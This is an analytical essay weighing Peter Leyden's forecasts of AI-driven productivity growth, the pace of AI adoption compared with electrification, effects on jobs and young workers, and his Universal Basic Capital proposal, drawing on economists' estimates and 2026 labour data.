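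Leyden doesn't assume that pay will automatically keep up with productivity. His story of 2050 includes a "rebalancing between profits and wages", and he wants every citizen to own some capital. In the story, some people work as little as 20 hours a week. Someone who went from 40 hours to 20 while hourly pay grew by 4 percent a year would earn about $133,000 in 2050, which is still a good income but half the $267,000 they would earn at 40 hours.

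### From faster workers to a faster economy

DeLong's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the economy could gain if individual workers became more productive. Suppose that people who earn 20 to 30 percent of national income double their output, and that the extra output is worth as much as the existing output. Total output would then see a one-time rise of 20 to 30 percent, which over 25 years averages 0.7 to 1.05 percent a year. Added to the 1.5 percent pace of the 2010s, that would bring growth in output per hour to between 2.2 and 2.5 percent a year. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it is encouraging for Leyden's lower scenario.

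Getting to 4 percent is much harder. Output per hour in 2050 would have to be 84 percent higher than it would be at the 2010s pace, so the same workers would need to become four or five times as productive. Troynikov and Leyden both put their own gains in that range or above it. But the extra work would lose value long before workers reached that level, because nobody needs five times as many contracts or marketing plans. DeLong told the 2023 audience that mainframes, personal computers, the internet and mobile phones had made him about four times as productive since the 1970s. Output per hour in American business was only about two and a half times as high in 2024 as in 1973, and that includes growth from every other source.

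It is also unclear whether the growth would last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb made workplaces brighter and safer, so productivity grew faster while businesses were installing it. Once everyone had light bulbs, productivity stayed higher but its growth returned to normal. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and let factory owners redesign their plants, which led to further gains. The microscope made research itself more efficient, and inventions like that can raise growth for as long as the research continues.

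A one-time doubling of what knowledge workers can do would raise productivity a great deal, but growth would slow again once the doubling was complete. To sustain 4 percent growth for 25 years, AI would have to keep prompting new innovations across the economy, and probably make research more productive too. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the traits of a technology that does both, but they warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

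Optimists answer that AI can do the inventing. If it finds new drugs, materials and production methods, and helps build better AI, then each gain makes the next one easier and growth need not fade. This is the best argument for the 4 percent scenario, and the faster progress inside AI companies is some evidence for it. But a new drug adds nothing to output until it has passed clinical trials and gone into production. Over 25 years many discoveries would reach that stage, so 4 percent isn't impossible, but it depends on AI transforming research as well as office work.

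### What the US data show so far

US productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, calculates that output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. AI could be contributing by now, but he doubts that it started the speedup, because spending on AI was still tiny in 2022 and Americans were changing jobs and founding companies at unusual rates after the pandemic.

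Syverson also checked whether productivity growth had risen most in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. It had, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because retailers use little AI but still saw a big improvement. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though he admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is living "dangerously".

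Others are more confident. Imas reports that Brynjolfsson sees AI's effect in the US data, and that Jason Furman, previously a skeptic, came to agree in March 2026. Furman put growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent over the latest year. That growth has since slowed to 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary too much to prove anything.

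The official figures may also miss some of the gain. When a company pays its staff to reorganize work around AI, statisticians count the cost but usually don't count the better organization as an investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and his coauthors found that the low phase can last more than a decade. This delay helps Leyden's case but makes his forecast hard to test, because slow growth in the 2020s would be consistent with either a later boom or no boom.

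Companies mostly report small effects. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs in which AI raised labor productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing and construction. The finance chiefs expected roughly twice as much in 2026. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey finding that 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide operating profit. Profit is an imperfect guide to productivity, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, but a boom on Leyden's scale should eventually be visible at more than a fifth of the companies using AI.

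The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which calculated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, just under 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. This was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but the 5 percent is out of date because AI agents can now do much longer and more varied work. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent corresponds to a gain of about 1 percent in output per hour. By 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis was already estimating a gain of up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, though it relied on workers' own reports of the time they saved.

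Acemoglu was probably too pessimistic, but measured growth is still far below Leyden's higher scenario as he wrote it. TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, according to FRED, and would have to grow almost five times as fast to reach 4 percent.

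## How fast does he expect AI to spread, and what happens to jobs and wealth?

Leyden expects AI to spread faster than electricity or the internet did, but by 2026 he had become more patient about the economic payoff. He thinks AI will disrupt the careers of educated office workers first, and that people who lose their jobs will find new ones, as farmers did. He also thinks the richest Americans will pull even further ahead unless the country changes how it shares the new wealth, so he wants every citizen to own a piece of the AI economy.

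### From "weeks" to "some time"

Leyden wrote that almost all workers could have an AI assistant "in the next few years", and that it could double their productivity. Peter Schwartz, his coauthor on *The Long Boom*, gave the shortest timeline, in a talk at the June 2023 event that Leyden wrote up. Schwartz had two human assistants to handle the complexity in his life, and he said everyone in the audience would very shortly have an AI that did the same. "I mean weeks. I don't mean years," he said. A month earlier, Kanjun Qiu, who ran an AI research lab, had told Leyden's first audience that a highly capable executive assistant was a year or two off.

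Schwartz was wrong, unless a chatbot counts as an assistant. Anyone in the room could have opened a ChatGPT account that night, but nobody could have relied on it to book a trip or follow up on a late reply unsupervised. Leyden's date looks about right for the assistant but not for the doubling.

In *What if you could start civilization over with AI?* (June 2025), Leyden said AI would almost certainly scale much faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. By March 2026 he was writing that adaptation "will take some time", but the narrator of his May 2026 story remembers the transition as unusually fast. Leyden stresses slow adoption when he is dismissing predictions of superintelligence, and fast adoption when he wants his readers to hurry. Both claims can be right only if people get hold of AI much faster than they change how they work, which is roughly what happened with electric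 motors.

### Why electric factories took 40 years

Electric motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building and powered the machines.

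At first, factory owners kept this arrangement and added motors to it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the "group drive" system, in which each motor turned a section of shafting for a group of machines. The old plants still worked, so it didn't pay to scrap them. In the 1920s owners built new plants and gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the rest.

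Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright credit other changes as well as the motors. Electricity had become much cheaper, and the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to prices in general, an hour of factory labor cost 50 to 70 percent more after 1920 than ten years before, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept them longer. The episode supports Leyden on the delay but is less reassuring about who gains. Factory workers got large raises partly because they had become scarce, and an AI that can do office work makes office workers less scarce.

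### Is AI different?

The economist Andrew McAfee thought the wait would be shorter this time. In *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI*, McAfee (2024) argued that generative AI can spread over the internet and that people can use it in ordinary language. He wrote the report as a visiting fellow at Google, which sells AI. According to Stackpole's summary in *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*, his main reason is that most of the infrastructure, such as internet-connected devices, is already in place. Leyden gives the same reason.

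The economist Robin Hanson quotes McAfee to disagree with him. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype of that time. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on the blog Overcoming Bias (GPT here means general-purpose technology), he predicts that AI will take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth or how many people work. Steam, electricity and personal computers all brought their benefits only after businesses had reorganized around them, and he sees no reason for AI to be an exception.

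McAfee and Hanson disagree less than it seems. McAfee also expects the deepest effects to come when people use AI to rethink whole organizations, and Hanson doesn't deny that millions of people already pay for chatbots. They disagree about how long the rethinking will take, and having an internet connection doesn't determine that.

The infrastructure argument has also become less convincing. Leyden conceded in 2025 that companies could build more data centers, but said this would only extend what already existed. Companies worldwide will make more than $1 trillion in AI-related investments in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report. The argument still holds for basic access, because nobody has to run a new cable to each house as the electric companies did. It is weaker for agents that run all day, which need far more computing power than an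 occasional question does.

Sunil Paul, the entrepreneur who warned Leyden's first audience about "acceleration error", said that some technologies slow down because they "do not live on their own" but inside cultures and institutions. AI models have improved at an accelerating pace since he spoke, so his warning was a poor guide to progress in the laboratories, but it has been a better guide to how quickly everyone else adopts AI.

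In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where drugs that AI finds quickly still have to wait for clinical trials. Many people don't look for ways to shorten that wait, either because they assume superintelligence will remove the obstacle or because they are content to leave it in place. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by accepting more computer simulation.

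Hanson's historical argument has one weakness. AI can draft a new workflow and write the software for it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. If AI does much of the reorganizing, past delays are a poor guide to how long this one will last. But Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Reorganizing a hospital is very open-ended work, and the doctors have to agree to it.

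### How many people use it?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Goldman also tracks. CFi.CN reports a share above 60 percent in computing and publishing.

That is fast for a four-year-old product. Electric motors had spread far less after 17 years. But a business can use AI while most of its staff never touch it, and someone who asks a chatbot a question every few months has little more than access to AI. Daily use is a better sign that AI has become part of a job.

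People can use AI every day without anyone redesigning the work. In a 2023 survey that Stackpole cites, 28 percent of respondents used generative AI at work, more than half of them without their employer's formal approval. An employee who uses AI secretly can finish a report sooner, but can't change who reads it or whether the company needs it. Most businesses are probably still adding AI to their existing processes, much as factories first added electric motors to their old shafts.

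### Starting fresh

Leyden's answer to this problem is to design new systems instead of retrofitting old ones. In June 2025 he urged innovators in every field to ask repeatedly, "If you could start fresh with AI, then what would you do?" He thinks attempts to fit AI into old systems will almost certainly fail, or at least work less well than a new design.

His main example is the school. Teachers now take about 30 children at a time through 13 grades, which Leyden compares to an assembly line. He would start by giving each child an AI tutor that learns how the child learns and stays with them for years. Human teachers would keep their jobs as mentors, role models and emotional coaches. He applies the same question to health care and cities. An AI doctor would check each patient's data every day, and cities could build housing on parking lots once people share self-driving cars.

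The history of the factory supports him up to a point, since the big gains came from new buildings. But factory owners could wait until a new plant was worth the money, and a bad design cost them only their own investment. A school district can't close for three years while someone designs a better school, and the children in a failed experiment don't get those years back. Leyden partly allows for this by proposing that, where starting over isn't practical, advance teams draw up the new designs and everyone else move toward them as fast as possible. That is more sensible than the slogan, but it brings back the slow work of changing existing institutions.

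He also claims that startups building from scratch on a new technology "always win in the end", and cites Apple against IBM, Google against Microsoft and OpenAI against both Google and Microsoft. These examples leave out the hundreds of startups that also began from scratch and failed. NotebookLM, the tool he praised most in March 2026, is a counterexample from his own experience. It came from Google, which he had listed nine months earlier among the established companies that weren't setting the pace.

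Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform, but they value existing institutions for the stability they provide while everything else changes. Leyden is more willing to start over, and he even treats the Trump administration's dismantling of federal agencies as a chance to rebuild them around AI.

### Tasks, jobs and farmers

Leyden thinks machines take over tasks and people move on to harder ones. At the July 2023 event, Gary Bolles, who wrote a book on the future of work, said that software only automates tasks, and that managers decide whether enough tasks have been automated to eliminate a job. Suppose AI does half the work of ten copywriters. Their employer can sell twice as much copy, or keep five of them and let the other five go, even though AI automated only half of each job. Bolles thought the choice would depend a lot on how much power workers have.

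Leyden says that farming employed 90 percent of American workers at the country's founding, 40 percent in 1900 and 1 percent in 2023, yet unemployment in 2023 was near a 50-year low. McAfee says that more than 85 percent of US job growth since 1940 has been in occupations that didn't exist before. These figures make a strong case that an economy can lose most of its old jobs without running out of work.

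But farming shrank slowly. By Leyden's figures, its share of the workforce fell by an average of about a third of a percentage point a year after 1900. At that pace, many farmers could keep farming until they retired, while their children took jobs in town. AI may instead hurt young people entering the workforce. In *America's next grand mission* (August 2025), Leyden predicted that new graduates would be especially exposed because they usually start out on the simple, tedious work that AI will automate first.

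A tractor also couldn't do the factory and office jobs that farm families moved into. Leyden is surely right that humans never run out of problems to work on, but employers will give new problems to whoever can solve them most cheaply. If AI can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, there may be plenty of new work but few new jobs. People could also stay employed but earn less, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure. If an AI can produce a sound contract for $20, a lawyer can't charge much more for the same contract.

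Leyden's best answer to job losses is that people will want other people to do some kinds of work, such as teaching. He may be right, and such jobs could employ many Americans. But he also pictures versatile robots on building sites in 2050, so he can't count on manual work to employ the people AI displaces.

### What the job figures show

In 2023 Leyden wrote that job losses and inequality would "really bite first". By late 2026 they had affected only a few groups. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a weak job market in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry, though by late October Goldman also saw effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

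Employers blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, by Goldman's count, while construction tied to data centers had 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. In October, employers blamed AI for only 1,200 layoffs, according to Wilkins.

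Neither number is very reliable. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman hasn't shown how it counts the layoffs. A company can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or lay people off because of AI without saying so. Few laid-off graphic designers can do the electrical work in a data center, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

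The evidence on hiring is more worrying. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Unemployment among young tech workers has also risen above the rate for tech workers as a whole. So Leyden's 2025 forecast about graduates was good. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 hope that AI would help people at the bottom more than those at the top, because the beginners who gain the most from AI on the job must first be hired.

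In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that displacement hurts workers aged 35 and over the most, because finding a job takes about five weeks longer and the new job is exposed to AI too. By contrast, farmhands who moved to factories no longer had to compete with tractors.

### Did software companies choose growth?

In March 2026 Leyden wrote that the first companies to feel AI's effects, mainly in software, had "mostly leaned into more growth rather than cost-cutting". He gave no figures. He acknowledged some layoffs and "adjustments to hiring out of college", but said there had been no mass layoffs of software engineers in 2025.

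He is right that the mass layoffs didn't come, and they didn't come in 2026 either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects what it calls a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. But Leyden also claims that software companies are expanding. Weak hiring doesn't disprove this, because a company can grow by getting more out of the staff it has. Still, if most software companies were expanding as he describes, beginners should be finding it easier to get jobs.

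A year without a recession is also an easy test. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, and that the bank thinks AI could displace one worker in 11. Leyden's own story depends on a strong economy. His narrator in 2050 says it persuaded most businesses to keep their workers and find new uses for them, and that AI startups hired many of the young workers whom older companies had turned away. If a recession comes before the boom, employers will have a reason to lay workers off instead.

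### A share for everyone

Leyden doesn't expect the market to spread the gains by itself. If Americans divide the new wealth as they have for the last 40 years, he writes, the richest 1 percent will pull further ahead, and workers who have lost their careers may try to tear the system down. He therefore favors "predistribution", which gives everyone a share of ownership so that the income is theirs from the start, over redistribution, which taxes people's income and gives some of it to others.

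His version is Universal Basic Capital, in which every citizen gets a share of productive capital and earns income from it over the long run. He lists several ways to set it up:

- The government could take a portion of AI companies' stock or a percentage tax.
- The levy could fall on the trillion-dollar companies that build the models, on any AI company worth more than some number of billions, or on every AI company above a minimal size.
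- The money could go to the federal government, a new national investment fund or each citizen's own account.

He justifies the levy by the public's contribution to AI. Taxpayers funded much of the research behind it, and they paid for universities and roads that AI companies rely on. The models also learned from text that people wrote and posted online. Almost every company in America relies on roads and universities, so that argument supports ordinary taxes better than a special levy. The argument about text is specific to AI and stronger, although many of the people who wrote it aren't American and would get nothing.

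To get a sense of scale, suppose the public owns 5 percent of companies worth $20 trillion in total, the stake pays 4 percent a year, and there are 340 million Americans. These figures are illustrative, and the 4 percent is a return on shares, unrelated to Leyden's productivity scenario.

- The stake is worth 0.05 × $20 trillion = $1 trillion.
- Each person's share is $1 trillion ÷ 340 million, or about $2,900.
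- The yearly income is 4 percent of that, or about $118.

Even if the public owned all of the companies, each person would get only about $2,350 a year. Paying each person a dividend of $1,000 a month would take about $102 trillion in capital. The payments could rise, because the companies could become far more valuable by 2050 and a fund that reinvested its income would grow. But for many years they would do very little for someone who has just lost a job, so Universal Basic Capital is a better answer to concentrated ownership than to unemployment.

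Leyden also appeals to the history of taxation, writing that for about 20 years after World War II the top federal rate was 90 percent on income above $400,000, or $4.8 million in today's money. It fell to 70 percent in 1965 and is now 37 percent. This is a good reply to the claim that high taxes on the rich rule out fast growth, since the postwar boom happened under them. But those were taxes on income, and a founder's fortune is mostly stock, which doesn't produce taxable income as its price rises until the owner sells. Even then, the tax on long-term gains was only about 25 percent for most of the period. Making companies hand over stock is a different policy, and Leyden's history doesn't show that it would work.

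He doesn't say how large the levy should be or which companies should pay it, and he mostly trusts the public and the industry to "work something out" politically. He thinks pressure will come from the middle and upper-middle classes, because AI threatens them and they have the money and connections to make politicians act, unlike the factory towns hurt by globalization, which had little influence. He expected this pressure to shape the presidential race that starts in early 2027, and he hopes that about 60 percent of Americans will eventually unite behind a new direction. He also reports that some tech leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, are discussing similar ideas, though he suspects that their opening offers may be too small.

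Leyden disagrees on this subject with techno-optimists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, though both want AI developed quickly and regulated lightly. Andreessen rejected universal basic income in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, and in 2024 he cited a proposed tax on very rich Americans' unrealized gains as a major reason for supporting Trump. His manifesto also makes a serious argument against Leyden, based on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else, largely through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, the public will get most of the benefit without owning shares, though lower prices help people less if they have lost their wages.
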